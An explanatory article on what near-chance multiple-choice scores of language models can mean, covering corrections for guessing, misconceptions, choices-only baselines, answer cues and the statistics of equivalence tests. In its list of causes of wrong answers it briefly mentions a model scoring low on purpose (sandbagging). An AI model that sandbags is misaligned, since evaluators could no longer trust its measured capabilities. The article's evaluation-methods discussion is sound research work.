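# Near-chance scores on hard multiple-choice questions: how to tell missing knowledge from guessing, bias and failed retrieval

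## What a score at the chance rate can mean

Each item on a multiple-choice test has a question and a short list of options. The answer key marks one option as correct, and the rest are distractors, wrong options written to look plausible. A large language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next) usually receives the question with all its options and replies with a letter. Its accuracy is the share of items on which that letter matches the key.

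*Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) traces the multiple-choice format to a reading test that Frederick Kelly devised in Kansas in 1914, and then to the US Army's intelligence tests of 1917. Researchers adopted the format for language models because it is simple to grade and resembles human exams. By the paper's count, multiple choice made up 32% of the tasks in HELM, a widely used evaluation suite, and 71% of those in the report that accompanied OpenAI's GPT-4.

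The chance rate is the share of questions that someone picking uniformly at random would get right on average. It is 1/c for a question with c options, which gives 25% with four options, 20% with five and 10% with ten. If questions differ in their number of options, the chance rate of the whole test is the average of 1/c over its questions.

Some models score near the chance rate. *Evaluating Large Language Models on Computer Science University Exams in Data Structures* (2026) reports 21.94% for Mathstral and 31.01% for a LLaMA model on multiple-choice exam questions, neither significantly above random guessing, while GPT-4o reached 56.71% and Claude 3.5 reached 61.53%. Concluding from these scores that the two smaller models don't know data structures is a further inference. People often make it when a model scores about 25%.

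A wrong answer can have several causes. One example question in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) is which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. Suppose a test lists four bands, including the correct answer, Oasis, and the model picks another.

- The model may never have learned the fact, because its training text lacked it or mentioned it too rarely.
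- It may store the fact and fail to retrieve it when asked in this way, which Calderon and colleagues call a recall failure and which accuracy alone cannot separate from a missing fact.
- It may have the fact and go wrong afterwards. A harder version of the item, about how many years passed between that gig and the band's first album, takes two dates and a subtraction, and the slip may be in the subtraction.
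- It may have the right answer without giving it. Some models lean towards one letter whatever the option says, some replies defeat the grading script, and a model might be scoring low on purpose (sandbagging).
- The key may be wrong, so that a correct reply counts as an error.

Only the first of these is ignorance in the ordinary sense. How much the difference matters depends on the purpose of the test. Nearly all of these cases are bad for a user who wants correct answers. But if the test was meant to show that a model lacks dangerous knowledge, a recall failure is much less reassuring than a missing fact, because a different prompt might bring the fact out.

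### The arithmetic of a score

A small formula shows how knowledge can vanish into a chance-level score. Suppose the model knows a share k of the items and gets all of those right. On another share, m, it has a firm misconception: it settles on a particular distractor and is always wrong. On the remaining 1 − k − m it guesses evenly among the c options and is right once in c tries. The expected accuracy is then

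$$\text{accuracy} = k + \frac{1-k-m}{c}.$$

If there are no misconceptions, m is zero and the formula can be solved for k:

$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/c}{1 - 1/c}.$$

The classical correction for guessing rescales accuracy so that the chance rate becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. With four options, the chance-corrected score is (4 × accuracy − 1)/3, so an accuracy of 40% becomes 20% and 25% becomes 0.

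The correction comes from schools. Kanzow and colleagues (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, found 21 scoring methods in 258 sources and traced this one to Holzinger in 1924, and a version for two-option items to McCall in 1920. Teachers knew it as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W is the number of wrong answers and C is the number of choices per item. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, explains the reasoning. Someone guessing blindly among four choices gets about three wrong for every one right, so three wrong answers suggest one lucky right answer, and the marker takes off one point for every three wrong. An examinee who knows nothing and guesses on 40 such items can expect 10 right and 30 wrong, for a score of 10 − 30/3 = 0. If nobody leaves a blank, dividing the teachers' formula by the number of items gives the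 equation for k above.

Some AI benchmarks still correct for guessing. *MuseBench* (2026), which tests how well models understand audiovisual art, applies the correction item by item because its questions have different numbers of options. A right answer earns 1, and a wrong one loses 1/3 if there are four options but only 1/9 if there are ten. *FactoryBench* (2026), which covers industrial machines, uses the correction for a similar reason. A model with a raw score of 0.5 on its sets of true-or-false statements "has demonstrated nothing", because the chance rate there is one half, but the same score on its four-option items is above chance.

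Correcting for guessing is a sensible way to put different formats on one scale, but it is less reliable as an estimate of how much a model knows, because it assumes that a test-taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called that assumption "usually totally implausible". Freeman (1952), in *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, had already gathered reasons to doubt it, including partial knowledge, the ability to rule out an option or two, and habits of answering by position. Frary considers the name "correction for guessing" a misnomer, since the result doesn't approximate what the examinee would have scored if guessing had been impossible.

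The correction for guessing also adds no information when a test-taker answers every item, as language models mostly do under the usual prompt. The corrected score is then a linear rescaling of the raw score, so rankings stay the same. On four-option questions, a corrected score of zero is equivalent to a raw score of 25%, though it looks more like evidence of no knowledge.

Item response theory, the modern statistics of testing, has a more flexible version of the formula. In the three-parameter model that Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025) apply to language models in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, the probability of a right answer is g + (1 − g)S. S rises from 0 to 1 as the test-taker's ability passes the item's difficulty, and g is the probability of success for someone far too weak for the item. Setting g = 1/c and S = k gives the classical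 formula with m = 0. Statisticians fit g to each item from real answers, so it can be above 1/c where the distractors are weak and below it where they are tempting. However, values fitted on people are a poor guide to models. Säuberli and colleagues compared curves fitted on pupils with the answers of 18 models, using four-option items from US national school tests. The correlations were weak, and on some fourth-grade history items they were negative.

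So misconceptions remain a possible explanation for a chance-rate score, and they can exactly offset what a model knows. Suppose a model answers 100 four-option items. It knows 15, has a firm misconception about 45 and guesses on the other 40. It gets the 15 right, the 45 wrong and, on average, 10 of the 40 guesses right. Its score is 25 out of 100, so its chance-corrected score is zero even though it knows 15% of the material.

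With four options the formula rearranges to accuracy = 1/4 + (3k − m)/4. Any mixture with three misconceptions for every known item therefore gives 25%:

| Knows | Misconceives | Guesses | Expected accuracy | Chance-corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 100% | 25% | 0 |
| 5% | 15% | 80% | 25% | 0 |
| 15% | 45% | 40% | 25% | 0 |
| 25% | 75% | 0% | 25% | 0 |

One might object that a ratio of exactly three to one would be a coincidence. It would, but a score needn't be exactly 25% for people to call it chance. If anything from 23% to 27% passes, a model that knows 15% of the items qualifies with misconceptions on anywhere from 37% to 53% of them. Nor are misconceptions exotic: test writers design distractors to catch misunderstandings. Frary (1980), in *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing on expected multiple-choice test*, proves that misinformation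 always pulls the expected score on an item below what complete ignorance would give. (When m is more than three times k, the whole test's expected score drops under the chance rate.)

Known items count as right in this formula, though, so k can't exceed the expected accuracy, and a model at 25% knows at most a quarter of the items. But k covers only the knowledge that the model shows in its answers, so this limit is little evidence of how much the model has stored. If the model stores a fact but fails to retrieve it, it guesses or is drawn to a distractor. A miskeyed item that the model answers correctly counts towards m, as does a reasoning slip that leads to the same distractor every time.

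One equation can't determine both k and m, so separating them takes another observation, such as how often the model abstains when allowed to. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 language models under scoring rules borrowed from education, including negative marking, where a right answer earns one point, a wrong one loses 1/(c − 1) and an abstention scores zero. If two of the models in the table took the test under that rule and abstained exactly when they would otherwise guess, both would score zero but their abstention counts would differ. The model with no known items or misconceptions would abstain on all 100 items. The model with 15 known items and 45 misconceptions would abstain on 40 and score 15 − 45/3 = 0 on the other 60.

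Real models judge their own knowledge less well. In the *Check The Scoreboard* experiments, the GPT models rarely abstained, while Command-R+, a weaker open-weight model, often did. The number of abstentions therefore depends on a model's willingness to abstain as well as its knowledge. But the models abstained more on graduate-level questions than on easier sets, so abstentions are still some evidence of missing knowledge.

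### Partial knowledge

Knowledge about a hard question is often partial. A student who cannot name the right enzyme may still rule out one of the four options, certain that it is a plant enzyme. Guessing among the remaining three gives an expected accuracy of 33%, and ruling out a second wrong option raises it to 50%.

The classical correction for guessing counts this partial knowledge as full knowledge of fewer items. Frary gives the example of an examinee who knows none of the answers to 15 four-option items but can rule out one wrong choice on each. The expected result is 5 right and 10 wrong, which gives a corrected score of 1⅔, although a score based only on known answers would be zero. If the examinee could rule out two wrong choices on every item, the expected corrected score would be a third of the items, the same as for someone who knows a third of the answers and guesses blindly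 on the rest.

Even modest partial knowledge, spread over a whole four-option test, lifts accuracy well above 25%, so a model whose true accuracy is 25% probably has little of it, unless something else is lowering its score. Mistaken elimination can do this, because a model that rules out the correct option gets the item wrong however well it chooses among the rest. Suppose that on half the items a model correctly rules out two distractors and guesses between the other two options, and on the other half it wrongly rules out the answer. Its expected accuracy is 50% on the first half and zero on the second, which averages to 25%, even though it fully knows none of the items and never guesses blindly among all four options.

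Educators measure partial knowledge more directly with elimination scoring, which *Check The Scoreboard* includes. The model lists the options it believes are wrong, and its score is the share of distractors it lists, or zero if it lists the right answer. Elimination scoring ranked the models differently than accuracy did, and the difference was larger than rewording the ordinary prompt would explain, so it seems to measure something that accuracy misses. However, Llama 3.1 models tended not to eliminate options, which lowers their scores regardless of what they know. Smaller models and models without a reasoning step also tended to be less consistent, for example eliminating an option they had chosen under ordinary scoring. Such unstable answers are hard to classify as firm misconceptions, so the formula's division into known, misconceived and guessed is an idealisation.

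### Recognising an answer and producing one

There is also a case for reading a chance-rate score as evidence of missing knowledge. A multiple-choice test includes the correct answer, so the model only has to notice that "Oasis" fits better than three other names. People find this easier than producing the answer themselves. Frary gives the example of a spelling test converted to multiple choice, where scores rise partly through lucky guesses and partly because examinees recognise a spelling they couldn't have produced. If recognition is the easier task, failing at it ought to be stronger evidence of ignorance than failing to produce the answer unaided.

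The evidence from language models mostly agrees. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) formally define producing an answer as finding a correct string among all possible strings, whereas multiple choice only requires separating one correct string from a few wrong ones. They gave the small model Qwen2.5-7B the hardest level of MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, both with and without options, and its accuracy was clearly higher with them. Of the problems it got right in only one format, 85% were ones it got right with options. Some of that gap must be luck, because guessing sometimes works with listed options but almost never without them.

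Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models on facts from Wikipedia, using questions that followed the order of the source text and questions that reversed it. When the models had to produce the answer, nearly all did worse on the reversed questions. GPT-5 fell from 82.9% to 74% on facts it had been shown to store. When the models had to choose among four options, the disadvantage disappeared, and nine of the 13 did better on the reversed questions. Since guessing helps equally in both directions, this change suggests that the models could recognise some answers they had failed to recall. Psychologists describe a human counterpart, the "feeling of knowing", in which people expect to recognise an answer they cannot recall.

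A wrong multiple-choice answer is stronger evidence of missing knowledge than a wrong free answer, as some invented figures illustrate. Suppose a model that has a fact picks it from four options 95% of the time but produces it unaided only 75% of the time. A wrong free answer is then about four times as likely from a model that lacks the fact as from one that has it (nearly 100% against 25%), while a wrong multiple-choice answer is 15 times as likely (75% against 5%). On these figures, the common inference that the model lacks the fact looks fairly good for a single item.

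But the factor of 15 depends almost entirely on the 95% figure. If a model handles lettered options badly, and picks the right one only 60% of the time when it has the fact, a wrong choice is less than twice as likely from a model that lacks the fact as from one that has it (75% against 40%). A wrong choice is then weaker evidence of missing knowledge than the wrong free answer was. The argument also applies best to single facts. When an item needs a calculation, seeing "14 days" among the options helps only a model that can check that answer.

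## Working out what a model with no knowledge would score

Before interpreting a score, it helps to work out what a model with no knowledge would get. The usual estimate is the chance rate, which is the average of 1/c over all items, where c is the number of options an item has. When c varies between items, this differs from 1 divided by the average number of options. For example, on a test with 50 two-option items and 50 six-option items, a blind guesser would on average get half of the two-option items and a sixth of the others right, or 33.3% overall. Dividing 1 by the average of four options gives only 25%.

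When a few questions have a different number of options, the chance rate often changes very little. Mantha (2026), in *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions*, tested small models on 3,842 questions from Indian medical entrance exams. Twenty questions had three options and the rest had four, so the chance rate was 25.04% rather than 25%.

Exams that mix formats take more work, because a guess is worth different amounts in different parts. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, do the sum for Vietnam's school-leaving exam, which has four-option items, sets of four true-or-false statements, and short answers with no options. A set of statements earns 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 or 1 point for zero to four correct judgements. Someone who flips a coin for each statement can expect

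$$\frac{1(0) + 4(0.10) + 6(0.25) + 4(0.50) + 1(1)}{16} = 0.306 \text{ points per set.}$$

The mathematics paper has 12 four-option items worth a quarter of a point each, four sets of statements and six short answers. Guessing earns an average of 0.75 points on the four-option items, 1.225 on the statements and nothing on the short answers, or 19.75% of the ten points available. The history paper has 24 four-option items and no short answers, and guessing earns an average of 27.25%. A score of 25% is therefore above chance in mathematics but below chance in history.

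Someone who knows which answer patterns the exam favours would score higher than even these figures. The pattern "true, true, false, false" is correct for 14.5% of the sets, compared with 6.25% if the key were balanced. Nguyen and colleagues picked the best fixed pattern using the keys of 19 exams, applied it to the twentieth, and repeated this with each of the 20 exams held out. The same pattern was best every time. It earned between 11% and 24% of an exam's total marks from the statements alone, compared with an expected 12% from coin flips, and did better than coin flips on 18 of the 20 exams.

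The no-knowledge baseline is the highest score a test-taker can reach without knowing the subject. It is often above the chance rate. Nobody can prove they have found the highest score, so in practice the baseline is the best result from several attempts to score well without that knowledge.

### How options give answers away

Because a question writer has to make one option defensible and the others only plausible, the right option tends to pick up exact terms and qualifications, while distractors can end up shorter, vaguer or slightly off. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) gives an example from an exam for Ukrainian judges, a question about what a person under 14 may do independently. The right option is to perform "minor everyday transactions", and one distractor replaces "minor" with "various". The Civil Code uses "minor", and "various" isn't legal language,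 so a reader who knows the code could choose between the two options without seeing the question.

The simplest check is to pick the longest option on every item and count how often it is right. This rule scores 27.8% on the judges' exam, where picking the option with the most words scores 30.1%. On one biology benchmark, the longest option is right 46% of the time. But Li, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, found that the rule did about as well as random choice on four commonsense tests. A poor result for this rule rules out only one cue. When many rules are tried, the best one may just be lucky, as with the best of many prompts. The Vietnamese study avoided this problem by choosing the rule on some questions and scoring it on others.

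An option can be a good guess because of its length, but also because it is a common answer. Mantha built a question-blind baseline, which ignores the question and picks the option that was most often correct in the training data. It scored 28.1%, three points above chance. This works because exam answers repeat. In the training data, 64.5% of questions shared their correct answer with at least one other question. The baseline has no basis for choosing when the options are new.

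The choices-only test is broader. It gives a model the options without the question and has it pick the one most likely to be correct. A capable model may use length, popularity, odd wording or a relation between the options, so researchers don't have to think of the cues in advance. However, a low score shows only that this model, with this prompt, found no cue it could use.

A shuffled-question control tests whether a model's score depends on the question at all. Mantha paired each question with another question's options and scored the answers against the original key for those options. Over 44 runs, average accuracy was 24.2%, while the best run with correctly paired questions reached 56.1%. A model that relied on popular answers would still have scored above chance. However, a fall to chance doesn't prove that the options are free of cues, because an unrelated question can lead the model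 to choose whichever option happens to resemble it. The question-blind baseline is therefore still needed to detect tests with predictable answers.

A contrast set applies the same idea more strictly. Balepur and colleagues' paper on the multiple-choice format shows two questions that both offer "the sun" and "rain" as options. One asks what some aerosols block to lower temperatures, and the other asks what increases moisture. A model that ignores the question and always gives the same answer to the same options gets exactly one of the two right, however good it is at spotting cues.

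### Where the choices-only test comes from

Li and colleagues ran an early version of this test on Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model from DeepMind, by comparing the probability the model gave each option's text on its own. On HellaSwag, which asks for the right ending to a short story from four candidates, Gopher scored 57.0% without the story and 79.1% with it. On PIQA, which offers two ways of doing a household task, it scored 73.2% without the task and 80.5% with it, so most of its lead over the 50% chance rate didn't depend on the question. On the other two tests, the options alone were little help in finding the answer. The HellaSwag score without the story also depended on model size, as the smallest model in the family, with 44 million parameters, got only 25.8%, close to the 25% chance rate.

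*Artifacts or Abduction* (Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger, 2024) tested four open models on three benchmarks, using ordinary lettered prompts that showed the answer options without the question. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than a rule that always gives the most frequent correct letter. The largest gain was 33 points, on HellaSwag, where people wrote the correct endings and a language model wrote the distractors, so a difference in style could give the answer away.

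To find the cause, they first tested whether the models had memorised the benchmarks. They showed the question with the correct answer in all four slots, so that only a remembered letter could help. With this prompt and two similar ones, the models almost never beat the simple rule. They also had the models judge each option separately as true or false. On ARC (school science questions) and MMLU (mostly college-level subjects), the models scored lower this way than when they saw all four options together, so part of the signal must come from comparing options, for example by noticing one even number among three odd ones.

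### A legal exam screened against one model

If a model can answer some items from the options alone, the obvious fix is to delete them. Ovcharov tried this on the Ukrainian judges' exam, which has 11,990 four-option items with official answers. Ovcharov told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, that the four options belonged to a hidden legal question, and asked for the letter of the most likely one. Ovcharov ran each item eight times, shuffling the options each time.

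Haiku scored 38.3%, with its correct answers concentrated on certain items. It got 1,419 items right all eight times and never got 3,517 others right. Pure guessing would produce about 0.2 items in the whole exam that were right all eight times. Ovcharov rejected every item that Haiku had answered correctly at least five times out of eight, a result that guessing would produce on 2.7% of items. Haiku scored 20.4% on the remaining 8,128 items.

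Tests with other models showed that the remaining items were not clean. The table gives some of the results. The habit column shows the score a model would get by choosing each letter at its usual rate, regardless of the options' content. This correction matters most for Llama 3.1 8B, which answered A on 92% of items.

| Model | Kept items, options only | Expected from letter habit | Rejected items, options only | Kept items, with question |
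|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 51.5% | 25.0% | 78.9% | 95.8% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.0% | 23.8% | 73.0% | 74.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 25.7% | 24.2% | 66.5% | 66.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.0% | 24.2% | 59.5% | 47.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.2% | 28.7% | 33.7% | 42.6% |
| Haiku 4.5 (did the screening) | 20.4% | 24.7% | 80.0% | 57.5% |

The first two columns of figures use nearly all the kept items, and the last two use samples of 200 rejected and 400 kept items. In November 2026 Ovcharov added newer models. Without the question, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 49.3% on the kept items and GPT-5.4 scored 34.9%, while three others scored within about three points of what their letter habits alone would give.

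The screening did remove real cues, since eleven of the twelve other models in the original comparison scored over 50% on the rejected items without seeing a question. But it could remove only the cues that Haiku could use. The items it kept are ones where Haiku tends to prefer a distractor, and a model with similar preferences makes the same mistakes on them. GPT-5.6 chose the same option as Haiku only 35% of the time, compared with 42% to 53% for ten of the other eleven models. It could apparently tell real law from invented law where Haiku could not. A baseline measured with one model is therefore a poor guide to another model's baseline, so the choices-only test should include the model whose score is in dispute.

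Shuffling the options doesn't help, because the cue is in the option's text. "Minor everyday transactions" is as recognisable at D as at C. Haiku's screening had already used shuffled options. Ovcharov tested this on 400 kept items by placing the right answer at A, B, C and D in turn. If a model ignores the content, its accuracy at each position is the rate at which it picks that letter, so the four accuracies add up to 100% and average 25%. GPT-5.6 averaged 50% and Sonnet 4.6 averaged 36%. Nova Pro, an Amazon model, averaged 27%, which was not distinguishable from chance.

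Memorisation is another possible explanation, because the exam has been public since July 2024. Ovcharov hid one distractor per item and asked models to reproduce it. Gemini 3.1 Pro nearly reproduced the exact wording on 8.6% of items and GPT-5.4 on 6.4%, so they had probably seen some of the exam. But without the question, they were no better at answering those items than the others. This is decent evidence against memorisation as the explanation for these two models, but Ovcharov didn't test GPT-5.6 this way.

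The right options may be copied from statutes. Ovcharov searched 280,059 editions of Ukrainian legislation for the opening words of every option. In 19.6% of items, exactly one option turned up, and it was the right one 65.1% of the time. Ovcharov counts this as an accuracy of 12.8%, below chance, and concludes that quotation isn't the mechanism. That conclusion seems premature, because the calculation counts the other 80% of items as wrong. Guessing randomly on those items would raise the search's accuracy to about 33%, better than any of the length rules. Still, copying can't explain everything, because Haiku scored above 33% and showed no clear advantage on items whose right answer was a direct quotation.

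Rewriting the distractors also failed to bring scores to chance. When Ovcharov replaced them with correct answers to other questions, Sonnet's choices-only score fell from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is far below chance. The four-choice questions in LEXam, a set of Swiss university law exams, did bring scores close to chance. Their options only point to statements in the question, as in "i and iii". GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8% on these without the question, and 80.8% and 64.2% with it. For a test written like this, 1/c is close to the right baseline.

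### Choosing without the question can take knowledge

A model that recognises the Civil Code's wording knows some law, so it seems wrong to call its choices-only score a no-knowledge baseline. The objection is stronger when the model infers the question from the options. Given the options styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can, a model might pick the can because it is the only drink. But it might also guess that the question is about recycling and answer that correctly, which takes the knowledge the item was written to test.

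Balepur and colleagues tested this in 2024 by having models write a question from the options and then answer it. On ARC and MMLU, this two-step method scored about as well as the plain choices-only prompt. Replacing the model's question with a random one lowered the score in 11 of 12 cases, so the models made some use of the questions they had written. They also examined 43 ARC cases where LLaMA-2 picked the right answer and its invented question was answerable. In 42% of these, the invented question had the same meaning as the original. Inferring the question therefore explains some of the models' success without the question, but not all of it.

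Reasoning models also produce written reasoning that can be examined. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models the answer options without the questions. All scored well above random choice, with GPT-5 at 55.7% on ARC. Balepur et al. then sorted the written reasoning of three models by strategy. The models sometimes used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 for being the "messiest" number, but more often they recalled facts, ruled out false options or guessed the question. On ARC, the guessed question matched the original 83% of the time when the model answered correctly and 9% of the time when it answered incorrectly. Shallow cues were more common when models answered incorrectly. The reasoning passed three standard checks of whether it reflects how the model reached its answer, though Balepur et al. treat it only as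 soft evidence.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026), a toolkit for finding flawed items, applies this distinction by having three strong models answer from the options alone and then guess the question. It flags a shortcut only if the models get the item right and the guessed question doesn't match the real one. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, this rule cut the share of suspect items from 83% to 6%. It flagged 31% of items in HellaSwag and 12% in MMLU. GPT-5, which judges whether the questions match, agreed with human labels 82% of the time. BenchMarker also searches the web for copies of each item and checks it against 19 rules for writing exam questions. These checks show that repairing a benchmark can introduce new flaws. When MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, added distractors written by language models, the share of items with an arguably correct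 distractor rose from 10% to 22%.

The 6% figure may make TruthfulQA look better than it is. Because the models answer before they guess the question, a model could pick an option by a shallow cue and then invent a question to fit it. Guessing the question is much easier once the model has the right answer. The 2024 method, which made the model write its question first, is less prone to this problem. The figure could also err in the other direction, since a model can use real knowledge to eliminate false statements without guessing the question. A score no higher than the model's own choices-only score is therefore best read as showing neither knowledge of the subject nor ignorance of it.

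Another approach is to make weak distractors less useful. Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, put the options of several related questions into one list and ask the model to match each question to its answer. With five four-option questions, there are 20 options to choose from. On QuALITY, a reading test, Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 95.5% to 92.3% and the much weaker Qwen2.5-7B dropped from 70.4% to 46.7%. The authors call the loss "elimination credit", meaning marks that a model had earned by ruling out a question's own weak options. (Some of it must also be lost luck, as the chance rate falls from 25% to 5%.)

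Pooling needs its own no-knowledge baseline, however. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.6% in the ordinary format and 23.4% with pooled options. The pooled score may not reflect knowledge, even though the chance rate is only 5%. A model might recognize from their form which four options belong together, such as four wavelengths or four enzymes, and match them to their question. Guessing among those four would then score 25%.

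### What this means for a score of 35%

Suppose a model scores 35% on a four-option test that is long enough to rule out luck. Its chance-corrected score is 13%, which looks like modest knowledge. Now suppose the same model scores 34% when it sees only the options. If it gets every item it knows right and falls back on its choices-only performance for the rest, the correction for guessing still works with b, the choices-only accuracy, in place of 1/c:

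$$k = \frac{\text{accuracy} - b}{1 - b} = \frac{0.35 - 0.34}{1 - 0.34} \approx 1.5\%.$$

On SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, Balepur and colleagues found that GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command-R scored nearly as well without the question as with it when they answered directly. The gap widened noticeably when the models reasoned before answering, so the direct-answer scores understated what they could do. Taken alone, though, a score like these can be clearly above chance without giving any reason to think that the model knows the subject.

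## How much a near-chance score can rule out

The 35% example assumed a test long enough to rule out luck, and many hard tests are shorter than that. Suppose a model answers 56 of 200 four-option questions correctly (28%). Random guessing would get 50 right on average, but 56 or more about 18% of the time. By convention, a result counts as significant only if chance would produce it less than 5% of the time, so this score is "not significantly above chance". People often shorten that to "at chance", which is a much stronger claim.

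A near-chance score doesn't show that a model knows none of the answers, because a test this short often misses real knowledge. On 200 four-option questions, a model needs 61 right answers to score significantly above chance. A model that knew 10 of the answers and guessed on the other 190 would average 57.5, and would fall short of 61 about 70% of the time. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, describes it as a common error to conclude from a non-significant result that there is no effect. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) still counts this among the most widespread misreadings in science.

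### What 56 out of 200 leaves open

A confidence interval shows which accuracies are compatible with a score. The usual version starts from the standard error, which measures how much a score would vary between equally long tests drawn from the same supply of questions:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\text{accuracy} \times (1-\text{accuracy})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.28 \times 0.72}{200}} \approx 3.2 \text{ points}.$$

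The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score, from about 22% to 34%. This range includes the 25% expected from guessing, so the model could know none of the items. Correcting the upper end for guessing gives (34.2 − 25)/75, so the model could also know about 12% of them.

Even the 12% upper limit holds only if the model has no misconceptions. If it held firm misconceptions about 30% of the items, the limit would rise to 22%, because three misconceptions cancel out the effect of one known item on the score.

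The usual interval is too narrow on small tests. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated thousands of small evaluations with known true accuracies. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a slightly different formula that works better on small samples. In simulations of 15-question tests with right-or-wrong scoring, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) found that the Wilson interval contained the true value 96% of the time and the standard t interval only 72%.

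For 56 correct out of 200, the Wilson interval runs from 22.2% to 34.6%, and the choice of interval method hardly matters. It matters more when a model scores "at chance" in one subject of a benchmark. If the model gets five of that subject's 20 questions right, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%. The upper end corresponds to knowing 29% of the items.

All of these figures are based on the assumption that the questions are independent. If several questions share a passage or a fact, a model tends to get them right or wrong together, so the test provides less information than the same number of independent questions would. Bowyer and colleagues found that a common adjustment for this problem also gives unreliable intervals on small tests.

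### How to show that a score is at chance

An equivalence test can show that a model's accuracy is close to 25%, though no test can show that it is exactly 25%. Both Lakens and Tomek et al. recommend using two one-sided tests. The researcher first sets a margin, say 3 points, and then tests two hypotheses, that the true accuracy is at least 28% and that it is at most 22%. If the researcher can reject both at the 5% level, they can conclude that the accuracy is within 3 points of chance. This amounts to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between 22% and 28%.

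The 90% interval for 56 correct answers out of 200 runs from about 23% to 33%, so the model fails this test too. Its score is neither significantly above chance nor demonstrably close to it. No score on 200 questions could pass, because even a model that got exactly 50 right would have an interval from 20% to 30%. A model scoring exactly at chance would need about 560 questions to pass.

A test of 560 questions would still fail most models whose true accuracy is 25%, because their scores would rarely land close enough to the middle. Zarathu's *Calculate Sample Size Needed to Test 1 Proportion*, an online calculator, uses a textbook formula for the number of questions needed to pass with a given probability, known as the power of the test. If the true accuracy p equals the chance rate, the formula reduces to

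$$n = p(1-p)\left(\frac{z_{1-\alpha}+z_{1-\beta/2}}{\delta}\right)^2 = 0.25 \times 0.75 \times \left(\frac{1.645+1.282}{0.03}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}785.$$

Here δ is the margin. The 1.645 comes from the 5% error rate of each test. The 1.282 comes from 80% power, with the remaining 20% split equally between scores that come out too high and too low.

The required number of questions is inversely proportional to the square of the margin, so a margin of 1 point takes nine times as many questions as a margin of 3 points, or about 16,000. The number also grows if the model's true accuracy is slightly off 25%. If it is 26%, showing that it lies within 3 points of chance takes about 3,000 questions.

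If the only concern is undetected knowledge, only the upper limit matters, so one test is enough and 80% power takes about 1,290 questions. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) also uses the same formula for two-sided claims, which understates the number of questions needed. With 1,290 questions, the power to establish a two-sided margin of 3 points is only about 60%.

Many hard tests are far smaller than this. GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), it contains the questions from the full GPQA set that both expert checkers answered correctly and most skilled non-experts got wrong. WMDP-Bio Robust has 868 biology questions that serve as a proxy for dangerous knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) made it in *Deep Ignorance* by removing questions that models could answer by shortcuts. MMLU is much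 larger, with 15,908 questions according to *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025). The table shows the smallest margin that each test could establish with 80% power for a model whose true accuracy is 25%.

| Test | Questions | Smallest margin | Chance-corrected score at the upper edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | ±9.0 points | 12% |
| GPQA, full set | 448 | ±6.0 points | 8% |
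| WMDP-Bio Robust | 868 | ±4.3 points | 6% |
| MMLU | 15,908 | ±1.0 point | 1.3% |

A chance-level score on GPQA Diamond probably shows, at most, that the model's accuracy is between 16% and 34%. A test with more options needs fewer questions to reach the same margin, because lucky guesses are rarer and vary less in number. With ten options, a margin of 3 points takes only 857 questions.

Choosing the margin requires judging the consequences of overlooking a small amount of knowledge. Three points above chance on a four-option test corresponds to knowing 4% of the items if there are no misconceptions. That might be negligible for a general science exam but not for a test of weapons knowledge, where a few facts could matter a lot. The researcher should also choose the margin before seeing the score, because afterwards it is always possible to pick one wide enough to include it. Singh audited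 16 published claims that a compressed model performed as well as the original and found none with a margin set in advance.

Some studies run equivalence tests, but the results are often inconclusive. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the US law school admission test under three different prompts. On 1,037 questions, the prompt made no significant difference to the two small models. But neither model passed any of its nine equivalence tests at a margin of 2 points, so the prompt may still have mattered. Ku didn't run equivalence tests on the newest exam because its 77 questions were too few. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), which examines a test of whether models give in to users, labels one of its multiple-choice results "unresolved" because the item pool was too small to give a bound tighter than 15.2 points either side of zero.

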